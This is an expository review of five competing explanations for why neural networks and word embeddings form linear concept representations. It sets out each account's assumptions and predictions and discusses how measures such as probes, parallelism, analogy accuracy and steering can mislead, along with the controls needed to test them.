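# Testing explanations of why neural networks form linear representations

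## Linear representations and five explanations for them

A linear representation encodes a concept as a consistent direction among the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a neural network computes internally. In the standard example, which uses word vectors, "king" minus "queen" points in roughly the same direction as "man" minus "woman", so a single direction represents gender whether or not the person is royal. Researchers have since found such directions in large language models for sentiment, for translation between languages, and for the latitude and longitude of places. Much of interpretability research, the effort to work out what a trained network computes, relies on these directions. Researchers use linear classifiers to detect concepts in a model's internal vectors, or add a direction to those vectors to change the model's behaviour. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey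 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

These directions form during training without anyone designing them. Training adjusts the network only to improve its predictions, and in principle a different internal arrangement could predict just as well. Researchers have not settled why the directions form, and there are at least five competing explanations.

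### Vectors, layers and the softmax

A neural network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors between input and output are called the network's internal vectors, or representations.

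A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its final layer produces one vector for the whole context x, the embedding f(x). The model also stores one vector for each token y that could come next, the unembedding g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is the token's score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

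p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

ln [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

The left side is the log-odds of "king" against "queen". The difference between two tokens' unembeddings therefore determines how much each context favours one token over the other. Two of the five explanations start from this identity.

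Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe are simpler and learn only from which words occur near each other. They give each word two vectors, a word vector for when it is the word in focus and a context vector for when it is a neighbour of another word. Users generally discard the context vectors after training. Here, "embedding" means the word vector.

### What counts as linear

A concept vector is the difference between the representations of two inputs or words that differ in only one concept, such as king minus queen. A concept has a linear representation when its concept vectors point the same way whatever the other concepts are. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, require these vectors to be positive multiples of one fixed vector, so they can differ only in length. Parallelism measures how closely a representation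 meets this condition, using the cosine similarity between concept vectors for one concept in different contexts. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this measure "abstraction", a term they take from neuroscience.

It helps to see what would spoil a linear representation. Let s be +1 for male and −1 for female, and c be +1 for royal and −1 for common. One can always write the vectors for king, queen, man and woman in the form

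m + s·a + c·b + s·c·e,

where m is their average, a is the gender part, b the royalty part, and e an interaction part that depends on the combination. King minus queen then comes to 2(a + e), and man minus woman to 2(a − e). With no interaction part the two are identical. If e is at right angles to a and half as long, parallelism falls to 0.6; if it is equally long, parallelism is zero. Yang and colleagues build their theory on a decomposition of this kind, and it gives all five explanations a common target: why would training keep e small next to a?

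Parallelism is a stricter property than linear readability. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from internal vectors. If a, b and e are at right angles to one another and a and e have equal length, a probe along a can classify the gender of all four words correctly even though the two concept vectors are perpendicular. So a successful probe is not enough to establish a linear representation in the sense used here.

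The phrase is also used more loosely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an influential definition, that features of the input correspond to directions in the network's internal space. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later acknowledged that this wording combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, adding to one another and scaling with intensity. Anthropic's researchers cared about the second claim, which allows a feature to occupy several dimensions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some features are linear directions, from a strong one, that all features are, which already has counterexamples.

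Even the evidence from word vectors is inconsistent. GloVe vectors reportedly solved 75% of one set of analogies by vector arithmetic, but Lee and colleagues note that the figure dropped below 30% on a larger and more varied benchmark. An explanation that predicts a perfectly linear representation of every concept would therefore predict more linearity than the evidence shows.

### The word-analogy theories

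The first explanations concerned word vectors alone. Mikolov and colleagues had reported the king and queen arithmetic in 2013, and the following year Levy and Goldberg showed what word2vec was implicitly doing. At its optimum, the inner product of one word's word vector with another word's context vector equals the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), up to a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would give. Pennington and colleagues, who built GloVe, conjectured in the same year that analogies work because of a regularity in ratios:

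p(w | king) / p(w | queen) ≈ p(w | man) / p(w | woman), for every word w.

Suppose the probability of "crown" appearing near "king", divided by its probability of appearing near "queen", equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman", and that this holds for every other word in the vocabulary. Then the table of log probabilities has no interaction term, meaning that king and queen differ by the same amounts as man and woman. The same is true of vectors that reproduce the table.

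Between 2016 and 2019 several groups tried to prove this, each objecting to the previous group's assumptions. Arora and colleagues modelled text as a random walk through a space in which word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Gittens and colleagues relied on paraphrase, where one word can stand in for a set of others, but their proof required all words to be equally common, which they are not. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, dropped both assumptions and proved the ratio conjecture for word2vec, assuming the vectors reproduce the table exactly. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, criticized that proof. They went back to paraphrase and wrote out the errors explicitly. In their account, the vector for "king" equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", plus one term for how imperfect the paraphrase is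 and others for how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other.

None of these theories dealt with networks that read whole sentences, but the ratio condition reappears in both the log-odds account and the co-occurrence account.

### Explanations from the architecture and the softmax

According to the linear-reader account, networks form linear representations because the next operation on an internal vector is usually a matrix multiplication. Each neuron in the following layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If gender lies along a fixed direction, a neuron whose weights match that direction can detect it in one step. If gender were encoded nonlinearly, the network would need more layers to extract it. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, give the fullest statement of this view and call linear representations "the natural format" for a neural network.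 They add that layers also produce directions easily, since a neuron that matches a template responds more strongly the better the match, and that directions may let a network apply what it learns about a concept in one setting to another.

The main assumption is that training favours codes that later layers can use with little computation. Elhage and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and accept that a network with several layers can build and read non-linear codes. Lee and colleagues describe a closely related idea, that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation, as largely speculative. Even if the assumption holds, readability does not imply parallelism without the further assumption that features add up without interacting. A later layer needs only some direction along which gender is visible, and can ignore an interaction part at right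 angles to it.

The log-odds account, from Jiang and colleagues, is much more exact. They model language with hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these and leaves others open: "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". Now suppose that the trained model's log-odds of male against female come to the same constant κ in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. By the softmax identity above,

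f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = κ = f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) for all such contexts x.

If two vectors have the same inner product with every embedding f(x), their difference has no component in the span of those embeddings. The interaction part is zero within that span.

The theorem depends heavily on this assumption. Jiang and colleagues argue that it holds when the concepts are statistically independent. When a concept depends directly on n others, they prove only that its concept vectors lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, or eight when n = 3. The assumption also covers contexts where neither token is possible. Once a context establishes that the next word is royal, the model of language gives "man" and "woman" probability zero, so there is no true ratio for training to match, yet the theorem still requires the learned ratio to equal κ. Jiang and colleagues regard matching log-odds in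 every context as too strict for real language, and they propose another mechanism that does not require it.

That mechanism is the gradient-descent account, and it concerns the contexts that do settle the concept. Take one context that settles gender as male, with embedding f₁, and one that settles it as female, with embedding f₀. Write Δ for g(king) − g(queen). To predict well, the model must make "queen" vanishingly improbable after the first context and "king" after the second, so f₁·Δ must be large and positive and f₀·Δ large and negative. This is a two-way classification problem in disguise, with Δ in the role of the classifier and the two embeddings as the points to separate. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, takes the form

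exp(−f₁·Δ) + exp(f₀·Δ).

Many directions of Δ separate the two points, and lengthening Δ along any of them drives the loss towards zero. The loss alone therefore does not determine the direction, but gradient descent does. This standard training method repeatedly shifts the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that, on a loss of this type, it converges to the max-margin direction, which keeps the nearest points as far as possible from the dividing boundary. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, and is f₁ − f₀ if the two have equal length. The concept vector for man and woman has to separate the same two points, so it turns towards the same direction, and parallelism tends to 1 as training continues.

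In a second theorem, Jiang and colleagues train the embeddings as well, starting from orthogonal vectors of matched lengths, and prove that the difference f₁ − f₀ also aligns with the unembedding differences. Both theorems isolate one small part of next-token prediction, learning near-zero probabilities, and simplify its loss. The main assumption is that this part largely determines the direction of concept vectors in a full model. In their simulations on artificial data, where the hidden concepts are known, the concept vectors were almost perfectly parallel.

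### Explanations from the text and the course of training

Jiang and colleagues take concepts as given and work out what the softmax does with them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from how often words appear together in text, and treats learning word vectors as factorising a matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for every word, and each entry records how much more often a pair of words appears together than it would by chance. Factorising the matrix means finding a short vector for each word so that the inner product of any two vectors reproduces the entry for that pair. The best short vectors come from the matrix's main eigenvectors, which are the patterns across the vocabulary that account for most of the matrix. A model with K dimensions keeps the top K eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of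 its eigenvalue.

Four words are enough to show how this produces parallel concept vectors. Suppose sharing a royalty status adds r to a pair's PMI and differing in it subtracts r, while gender does the same with g. The table then has two patterns, royal against common and male against female, and the factorisation gives

king = (√r, √g), queen = (√r, −√g), man = (−√r, √g), woman = (−√r, −√g).

Both gender differences equal (0, 2√g). If r is larger than g and the model keeps only one dimension, the gender difference disappears, and king and queen have the same representation. Korchinski and colleagues work out the general case with a model in which every word is a set of yes-or-no attributes.

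They mainly assume that each attribute of a word independently affects which words appear near it. The effects then multiply in the probabilities and add in the logarithm, so the PMI table has no interaction terms. They also object to the random-walk theory of Arora and colleagues. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, as it assumes, the leading eigenvalues would be equal, but in real text they vary widely, so some patterns matter far more than others.

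Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this account to language models. They work with a close relative of PMI, the excess of observed over chance co-occurrence divided by the average of the two, and derive other shapes from it besides parallelograms. For example, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so the eigenvectors of a table of these statistics arrange the months in a circle. The proofs apply to word-embedding models. For large language models, the evidence is a close match between predicted and measured shapes, along with earlier findings that these models learn pairwise word statistics before more complicated ones. This support is weaker because a language model's internal vector depends on a whole context rather than a single word.

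The learning-dynamics account describes how parallelism changes during training. Yang and colleagues consider data with two binary concepts, called shape and colour. The inputs and the targets (the outputs the network should produce) each have a shape part and an interaction part. In a linear network (one without the non-linear functions between layers), each part of the internal representation grows at a rate set by its strength in the inputs and in the targets. Parallelism at the end of training therefore depends on both the inputs and the targets, and it is perfect if either has no interaction part. Greater depth brings the last layer closer to the targets, and smaller initial weights let parallelism rise higher before it settles. Yang and colleagues obtain exact solutions for the whole course of training, but they need strong assumptions: symmetric data, an output layer that is always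 at its optimum, and a squared-error loss instead of the softmax. They extend part of the theory to very wide networks with one non-linear layer.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Some of these explanations can be true together because they concern different vectors, in different parts of a network.

| Account | Part of the network covered | Kind of support for the mechanism |
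|---|---|---|
| Linear-reader | Any layer that a later layer reads | Informal argument (Elhage and colleagues) |
| Log-odds | Unembeddings, within the span of the final-layer embeddings | Theorem for the softmax (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Gradient-descent | Unembeddings and final-layer embeddings | Theorems for a simplified part of the softmax loss (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Co-occurrence | Word vectors; internal vectors of language models by extension | Theorems for word vectors, measurements for language models (Korchinski and colleagues; Karkada and colleagues) |
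| Learning-dynamics | All hidden layers of a linear network; one very wide non-linear layer | Exact solutions for a squared-error loss (Yang and colleagues) |

Lee and colleagues point out that the softmax formula describes only the last vector before the unembedding, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues therefore don't justify a probe on a middle layer, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose.

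In the log-odds explanation, Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning conditional probabilities and is not specific to the choice of architecture. In the linear-reader explanation, Elhage and colleagues trace it to the matrix multiplications from which networks are built. But the inner product f(x)·g(y) is itself a matrix multiplication, so one can also see the log-odds explanation as a precise version of the linear-reader explanation for the one layer where the reader is known exactly.

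The log-odds and gradient-descent explanations are compatible by design, because the first covers contexts that leave a concept open and the second covers contexts that settle it. They differ on concepts that depend on each other, where the log-odds theorem allows concept vectors to spread over several dimensions but the gradient-descent argument still leads to a single direction.

The sharpest conflict is between the gradient-descent and learning-dynamics explanations. The first predicts that parallelism approaches 1 whatever the data, while the second predicts that it can overshoot and then settle at a lower level that depends on the data. Yang and colleagues show an image-recognition network whose parallelism rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the loss. The exponential loss never reaches zero, so concept vectors keep growing in the favoured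 direction and any interaction part becomes negligible by comparison. With a squared-error loss, growth stops once the network reaches a finite target. Language models train on the softmax loss, which would seem to favour Jiang and colleagues' explanation, but they train for a limited time and on far more than the isolated subproblem.

The co-occurrence account is the easiest to combine with the others. It shares the ratio condition with the log-odds account and adds a ranking of concepts by eigenvalue, since a concept with a small eigenvalue may not fit into the available dimensions. It also needs an explanation of how a network learns the main eigenvectors, which theories of training dynamics can provide. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats concepts as principal components of the training text's statistics and uses Saxe and colleagues' earlier solutions for two-layer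 linear networks to describe how a model learns them. The co-occurrence account does conflict with the gradient-descent account over the role of the text. If word statistics shape the geometry, changing them should change which concepts are linear, whereas the details of the statistics should matter much less if gradient descent on the softmax loss is enough.

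## What each explanation predicts and how to measure the outcome

All five explanations predict roughly parallel concept vectors, so finding such vectors in a trained network does little to distinguish between the explanations. A useful test checks for a result that one explanation rules out and another allows.

Most of the accounts rest on theorems of the form "if these conditions hold, concept vectors become parallel". Such a theorem rules out only cases where the conditions hold and the vectors are not parallel, so parallel vectors that arise under other conditions do not contradict it. For example, *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) shows that a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell words that occur together from words that do not, is enough to produce parallel lines in word vectors. This result does not contradict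 the softmax theorem of Jiang and colleagues, but it counts against any claim that concept vectors are parallel only because of the softmax.

### What each account rules out

The log-odds account ties the geometry to numbers that one can read off a model's output. Suppose g(king) − g(queen) is exactly parallel to g(man) − g(woman) and k times as long. The softmax identity then gives

ln [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = k · ln [ p(man | x) / p(woman | x) ] for every context x.

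So the two log-odds must rise and fall together across all contexts. If some context makes "king" three times as likely as "queen" but "man" and "woman" equally likely, the left side is ln 3 and the right side is zero, and no value of k can make them equal. A model that has learned those odds cannot have parallel gender vectors. The account therefore predicts that parallelism should fail for concepts whose odds depend on other concepts. It also predicts that a model that has matched constant odds will have no interaction part within the span of its embeddings. This is hard to check in ordinary text because nobody knows the true odds in each context.

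The gradient-descent theorem describes a limit as the number of training steps goes to infinity, and gives no rate. Parallelism that stayed at 0.7 indefinitely while the softmax loss kept falling would contradict it, but a run that stops at 0.7 doesn't. The theorem also needs contexts that determine the value of the concept in question but not the values of the others. Jiang and colleagues show in a three-concept example that with too few kinds of context, the direction for one concept can depend on the value of another. Unlike the log-odds account, the gradient-descent account also predicts that embedding differences align with unembedding differences.

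The co-occurrence account's predictions depend on which table the word vectors reproduce. Korchinski and colleagues compare the raw ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence with its logarithm. With d independent attributes, the logarithmic table has at most d + 1 patterns, and analogies hold exactly once the vectors have enough dimensions. In the raw ratios, the attributes' effects multiply, which creates extra patterns for products of attributes. For example, if three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in the symmetric version of the model, the product of the two strongest has strength 0.72, so it enters the vectors before the weakest attribute and adds an interaction component. The account therefore predicts that analogies from raw-ratio vectors will not keep improving as the number of dimensions grows. It also predicts that deleting every co-occurrence within pairs such as "king"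 and "queen" or "man" and "woman" should change little, because the rest of the vocabulary still follows the gender pattern. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover words with several meanings or attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues give the most specific prediction. Let ν be the squared size of the interaction part divided by the squared size of the concept's own part, measured once in the inputs (νx) and once in the targets (νy). In a linear network with one hidden layer, parallelism ends at

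(1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

If both ratios are 0.25, the final value is 0.6. One can measure both ratios before training, so the learning-dynamics account rules out every other final value. However, with very small initial weights, parallelism rises close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows without limit as the initial weights shrink. A run of fixed length can therefore end near 1 even though the eventual value is much lower.

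The linear-reader account rules out the least. A concept that later layers use but no linear probe can read should count against it, but Elhage and colleagues remark that one can redescribe non-linear codes as linear ones "with more exotic features". If any such redescription is allowed, no result could count against the account. A stricter version could be tested using the number of dimensions that linear reading requires. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the internal vector is a sum of fixed directions weighted by the features, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature. If at most k features are active at once, a non-linear decoder needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, while a linear decoder needs roughly k². Adding a bias and an activation function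 to the linear decoder, which makes it resemble a real neuron, barely reduces that number. A network that stored and used more features than its dimensions allow a linear decoder to recover could not be reading them all linearly.

### The predictions side by side

In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction that conflicts with another in the same row, and a dash means that the explanation makes no prediction on that question.

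| Question | Linear-reader | Log-odds | Gradient-descent | Co-occurrence | Learning-dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss matter? | No* | Yes: it must fit log-odds through a softmax* | Yes: it must keep rewarding larger score differences* | Yes: it decides whether vectors reproduce raw or logarithmic ratios* | — |
| Does the network matter? | Yes: a matrix multiplication must come next* | No, apart from the softmax* | No, apart from the softmax* | Only the number of dimensions* | Yes: depth, initial weights, activation function* |
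| Does parallelism reach 1? | — | Yes for independent concepts, not in general for dependent ones* | Yes, in the limit* | Yes for independent attributes, with logarithmic ratios and enough dimensions* | Only if inputs or targets have no interaction part* |
| When does it rise? | — | By the time the odds match the text | Throughout training; any fall is temporary* | — | Early, often past its final level, before falling back* |
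| In which layers? | Any layer that a later one reads | The final layer | The final layer | Word vectors | All layers, rising with depth if targets are more parallel than inputs |
| What happens when text is deleted? | — | Change only if the odds change* | Little, while some contexts still settle the concept alone* | Little for word pairs, more if the concept weakens across the vocabulary* | Change only if the interaction parts change* |
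| Which concepts fail? | Those that no later layer uses | Those that depend on other concepts* | None that some contexts settle alone* | Weak attributes, interacting attributes, graded ones such as dates* | Those with an interaction part in both inputs and targets* |

The row on layers has no asterisks because the accounts mostly cover different parts of the network. A comparison across layers could refute the prediction that parallelism rises with depth, but it could not confirm the log-odds account, which covers only one layer.

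The co-occurrence account doesn't predict when a network learns each pattern, but a prediction can be taken from *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, which replaces the softmax loss with a squared-error loss. The time to learn a pattern is then inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern twice as strong is learned in half the time. If this prediction failed, it would cast doubt on the learning dynamics taken from that paper, but not on the rest of the co-occurrence account.

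The predictions in the row on deleted text depend on which sentences are removed. Removing sentences that contain both "king" and "queen" barely changes the odds of either word in most other contexts, so several accounts predict the same small effect. An experiment could distinguish them better by removing sentences until "king" outnumbered "queen" by three to one in contexts about war, while leaving "man" and "woman" alone. The log-odds account predicts lower parallelism for gender. The gradient-descent account predicts little change as long as the contexts that determine gender remain. The co-occurrence account predicts an effect that depends on how much the deletion changes the main patterns in the co-occurrence table.

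### What makes a prediction risky

Four criteria help to judge how much a successful prediction counts for.

An explanation's proponents should state its predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Korchinski and colleagues built a model that explains four published observations, including the survival of analogies after word-pair deletion. The model is a real achievement, but those observations could not have refuted it, because the researchers already knew about them when they chose its assumptions. Testing the model therefore requires new predictions.

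A rival account should also predict a different outcome or make no prediction. All five accounts allow gender vectors to have positive cosine similarity, so finding it favours none of them. Finding that parallelism overshoots and then falls without recovering would be much more informative, because the gradient-descent account rules it out.

A prediction is also a stricter test of a theory if its value was fixed without fitting. Karkada and colleagues predict the curve formed by the word vectors for the months. Their prediction has a free parameter, the rate at which co-occurrence falls off with the time between two months. This parameter affects the height of each wave in the curve but not the number of waves per year, which the theory requires to be a whole number. A match in the heights could partly reflect the fit, so the wave counts are the stricter test.

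Finally, the theory should be tested on a system that wasn't used to build it. Jiang and colleagues run simulations on data drawn from the same model of hidden concepts that their theorems assume. The simulations could still have contradicted the theory, because they use the full prediction task, while the gradient-descent theorems cover only part of it. But a match in LLaMA-2, a language model trained on real text, is stronger evidence, because real text may not resemble their model. Yang and colleagues likewise develop their theory in linear networks, where they can solve the equations, then test it in convolutional image networks that violate several of its assumptions.

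Few tests meet all four criteria. One that meets two or three still carries some weight, provided one can tell which are missing.

### Five measures of the same vectors

Researchers mostly use five measures: the accuracy of a probe, parallelism, the accuracy of a probe moved to a new context, the accuracy of analogies, and the effect of steering, which means adding a concept vector to a model's internal vector and watching the output. A small example shows how far they can diverge. Give each word the vector

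s·e₁ + c·e₂ + b·s·c·e₃,

where s is +1 for male and −1 for female, c is +1 for royal and −1 for common, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ have length 1 and are at right angles. The number b sets the size of the interaction part.

A probe that reads off the first coordinate gets s exactly right for every b. The concept vector for gender, though, is 2(e₁ + b·e₃) among royal words and 2(e₁ − b·e₃) among common ones. Their inner product is 4(1 − b²) and each has squared length 4(1 + b²), so

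parallelism = (1 − b²) / (1 + b²).

Above b = 1 this is negative, and still the probe makes no mistakes.

Now train the probe on royal words only and test it on common words. It picks up the direction e₁ + b·e₃, which includes an interaction part that points the wrong way for common words. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a probe moved in this way:

error ≈ Φ(−L·α / 2σ).

Here L is the length of the concept vector in the new context, α is the parallelism, σ is the spread of the scores along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The table below uses σ = 0.5. It also shows the distance from king − man + woman to queen, which is 4b, and whether queen is still the nearest of the four words.

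| b | Parallelism | Error, probe trained on all words | Error, probe moved from royal to common words | Distance from queen | Queen nearest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3% | 9% | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% | 4 | No |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 2.3% | 92% | 6 | No |

The ordinary probe's error never changes, so it can't measure parallelism here. The moved probe tracks parallelism well, but its error also depends on L and σ. If L/2σ were 10 instead of about 2, a parallelism of 0.2 would give the same 2.3% error as perfectly parallel vectors in the table. Transfer between contexts is therefore a good measure for comparing the same network before and after a change, but a poor one for comparing networks with different amounts of noise.

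The weights of a probe are also a poor substitute for the concept vector. Suppose a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly in the same way, but the two probes are 135 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, a feature's representation vector must be nearly at right angles to the other features' probe vectors, but need not be to their representation vectors. Measuring parallelism therefore requires differences between the internal vectors themselves.

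Whether a probe succeeds can depend on the threshold chosen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adopts a definition from Prieto and colleagues in which a feature counts as linearly decodable if a linear decoder explains at least a share 1 − ε of its variance. If the best linear decoder explains 93%, the feature counts as linearly decodable with ε = 0.1 but not with ε = 0.05. The paper also points out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value that precisely, so a failed probe does not prove that the network cannot use the feature.

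Analogy accuracy depends on the list of possible answers. Korchinski and colleagues test 19,544 analogies in 13 families and count an analogy as correct if the right word is the closest in the whole vocabulary to the calculated vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports 99.2% accuracy for networks trained on sequences of digits, with analogies such as 217 − 310 + 350 ≈ 257, but the only possible answers were sequences that appeared in the evaluation's analogies. Both choices are reasonable, but the scores aren't comparable. In the four-word example, excluding the three words in the question, as is common, would leave queen as the only candidate, so accuracy would be 100% for every b.

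The effect of steering depends on which parts of the representation the later layers use. Adding the common-word gender vector to "queen" gives a point 4b away from "king". The output still switches gender perfectly for any b if the later layers use only the first coordinate, but it may not if they also use the third. Successful steering shows that a direction has the intended effect on the output, which is what matters for many practical purposes, but it does not show that the direction is the same in every context.

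Parallelism also has a weakness, because values below 1 depend partly on a choice of coordinates that the loss alone does not determine. In the example with b = 1, shrinking the third coordinate tenfold raises parallelism from 0 to 0.98. If the next layer's weights on that coordinate are enlarged tenfold to compensate, and no non-linear function comes in between, the network still computes exactly the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues use this kind of substitution to argue that the individual coordinates of a word embedding have no special meaning, and the same argument applies to angles. A parallelism of exactly 1 is unaffected, because parallel vectors stay parallel under any such change.

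Noise also lowers the measured parallelism. If each measured concept vector consists of a shared part and an unrelated part of equal length, the measured parallelism is about 0.5 even though the shared parts are identical. Averaging over many examples reduces this effect. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues found lower cosine similarities than in their simulations, which they attributed to the complexity of natural language and the possibility that abstract concepts take up more than one dimension. A single cosine is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

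### Three measurements that mislead

The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Lee and colleagues review, trained linear probes on a language model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes trained to read whether a disc on a given square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer of seven. Probes trained to read whether the disc was black or white reached only 62–75%, which on its own would look like evidence for a non-linear representation of the board.

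The four-vector example shows how both results can hold. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let c be +1 if that player is black and −1 otherwise. The disc is black exactly when s·c = +1. Suppose the network represents ownership and turn as s·e₁ + c·e₂, with no interaction term. Ownership is then perfectly linear, but no linear probe can read colour better than chance, because colour is the product of the two coordinates. The real colour probes did somewhat better than chance, so the actual representation doesn't fit this form exactly, but the same set of vectors can still be linear for one description of the board and non-linear for another.

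The failure on colour doesn't refute the linear-reader account, since a player choosing a move needs to know whose discs are whose. But if researchers may search for a better description after every failure, no result could refute the account. The ownership result would count as a successful risky prediction only if someone had named ownership as the right feature in advance.

Analogy benchmarks also mislead, because they average over concepts. GloVe scored 75% on one benchmark and later scored below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. Both scores come from the same kind of question, "a is to b as c is to what?", and the same vector arithmetic. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether one finds linear representations depends on the model, the features and the evaluation data. A single average cannot test an account that predicts which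 concepts will fail. Suppose gender has a parallelism of 0.9 and some other relation 0.1. The average of 0.5 describes neither, and it changes whenever someone adds or removes questions of one kind. Testing the co-occurrence account in particular requires a score for each concept, to compare with that concept's strength in the text.

Nearly perpendicular vectors for different concepts can be misleading evidence, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular too. The typical cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest LLaMA-2 model. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrelated concepts have unembedding differences at right angles, and they report nearly perpendicular vectors in LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and Nandi (2024) later raised this objection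 to claims about orthogonal concepts. Golechha and Nandi also found that whitening, which rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

Near-right angles between concepts are therefore weak evidence for the theory. The same arithmetic makes parallelism more convincing. A cosine of 0.3 between two gender vectors is about 19 times the typical size for random vectors in that space, though well below the predicted 1. It shows that the vectors share something, but not whether any of the five accounts explains why.

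### Controls

Each of these problems suggests a comparison to run alongside the main measurement.

Permuting the labels guards against probes that succeed only because they have so many weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 1,000 examples, including a random one. Karkada and colleagues saw this effect when they trained probes to read a year from the vectors of historical dates. When the number of components available to the probe reached the number of training examples, its error on those examples fell to zero and its error on new ones peaked. Testing on new examples is therefore essential, and retraining on permuted labels shows how accurate the probe can be when the labels are unrelated to the vectors.

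To test parallelism, an experimenter can shuffle the word pairs, for example by comparing king − woman with man − queen, where the true pairs are king with queen and man with woman. The interaction parts cancel, and the vectors are 2(a + b) and 2(a − b), where a is the gender part and b is the royalty part. If gender is a much stronger pattern than royalty, these mismatched vectors are also nearly parallel. High parallelism for the correct pairs then reflects the strength of gender more than the precision of the pairing. Guo and colleagues (2025), in work that Lee and colleagues discuss, ran a similar permutation test and found that embeddings matched attributes such as gender, age and occupation more linearly than random pairings would.

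Any claim about learning should be compared against an untrained network, because the five accounts have to explain the difference that training makes to parallelism. A layer of random weights roughly preserves the angles between its inputs, so if images of red and blue shapes already differ in parallel ways as raw pixels, the first layer will show high parallelism before any training. The learning-dynamics account explicitly includes the parallelism of the inputs. But in a language model whose tokens start with random vectors, parallelism starts near zero.

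Random directions provide a baseline for steering and for angles between vectors. Adding any long enough vector to a network's internal state will change its output, so a steering experiment should compare the concept vector with random vectors of the same length. Other concepts provide a baseline that is harder to beat, because real concept vectors may share a common component that random vectors lack. Jiang and colleagues used this baseline in LLaMA-2, comparing the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence with the unembedding differences for 27 concepts. The average difference aligned better with matching language concepts than with unrelated ones.

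Beating a control is only a first step. Lee and colleagues point out that a statistical test can reject a specific alternative, such as the hypothesis that the vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, but cannot establish that the representation is linear. Such a test provides even less evidence about why a representation would be linear.

### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues argue in their survey that "the linear representation hypothesis", as most papers use it, is not testable. If the claim is that some features are linear, any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim didn't cover. They propose that each claim specify the model, the representation's location in the model, the feature, and the evaluation data. If h(x) is the internal vector for input x, a feature is linearly represented when some matrix W and offset b let W·h(x) + b predict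 the feature's value with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance. This definition covers both ordinary probes and linear relational embeddings, in which the value to predict is another word's vector.

In these terms, the Othello results are claims about different features of one model, and the two GloVe scores are claims about different data, so neither pair is contradictory. However, the definition is weaker than the one based on parallelism. In the four-word example, gender would meet the weaker definition for every b, including b = 1, where the two concept vectors are perpendicular. Researchers testing the explanations therefore also need to specify their measure and state in advance what value each explanation predicts.

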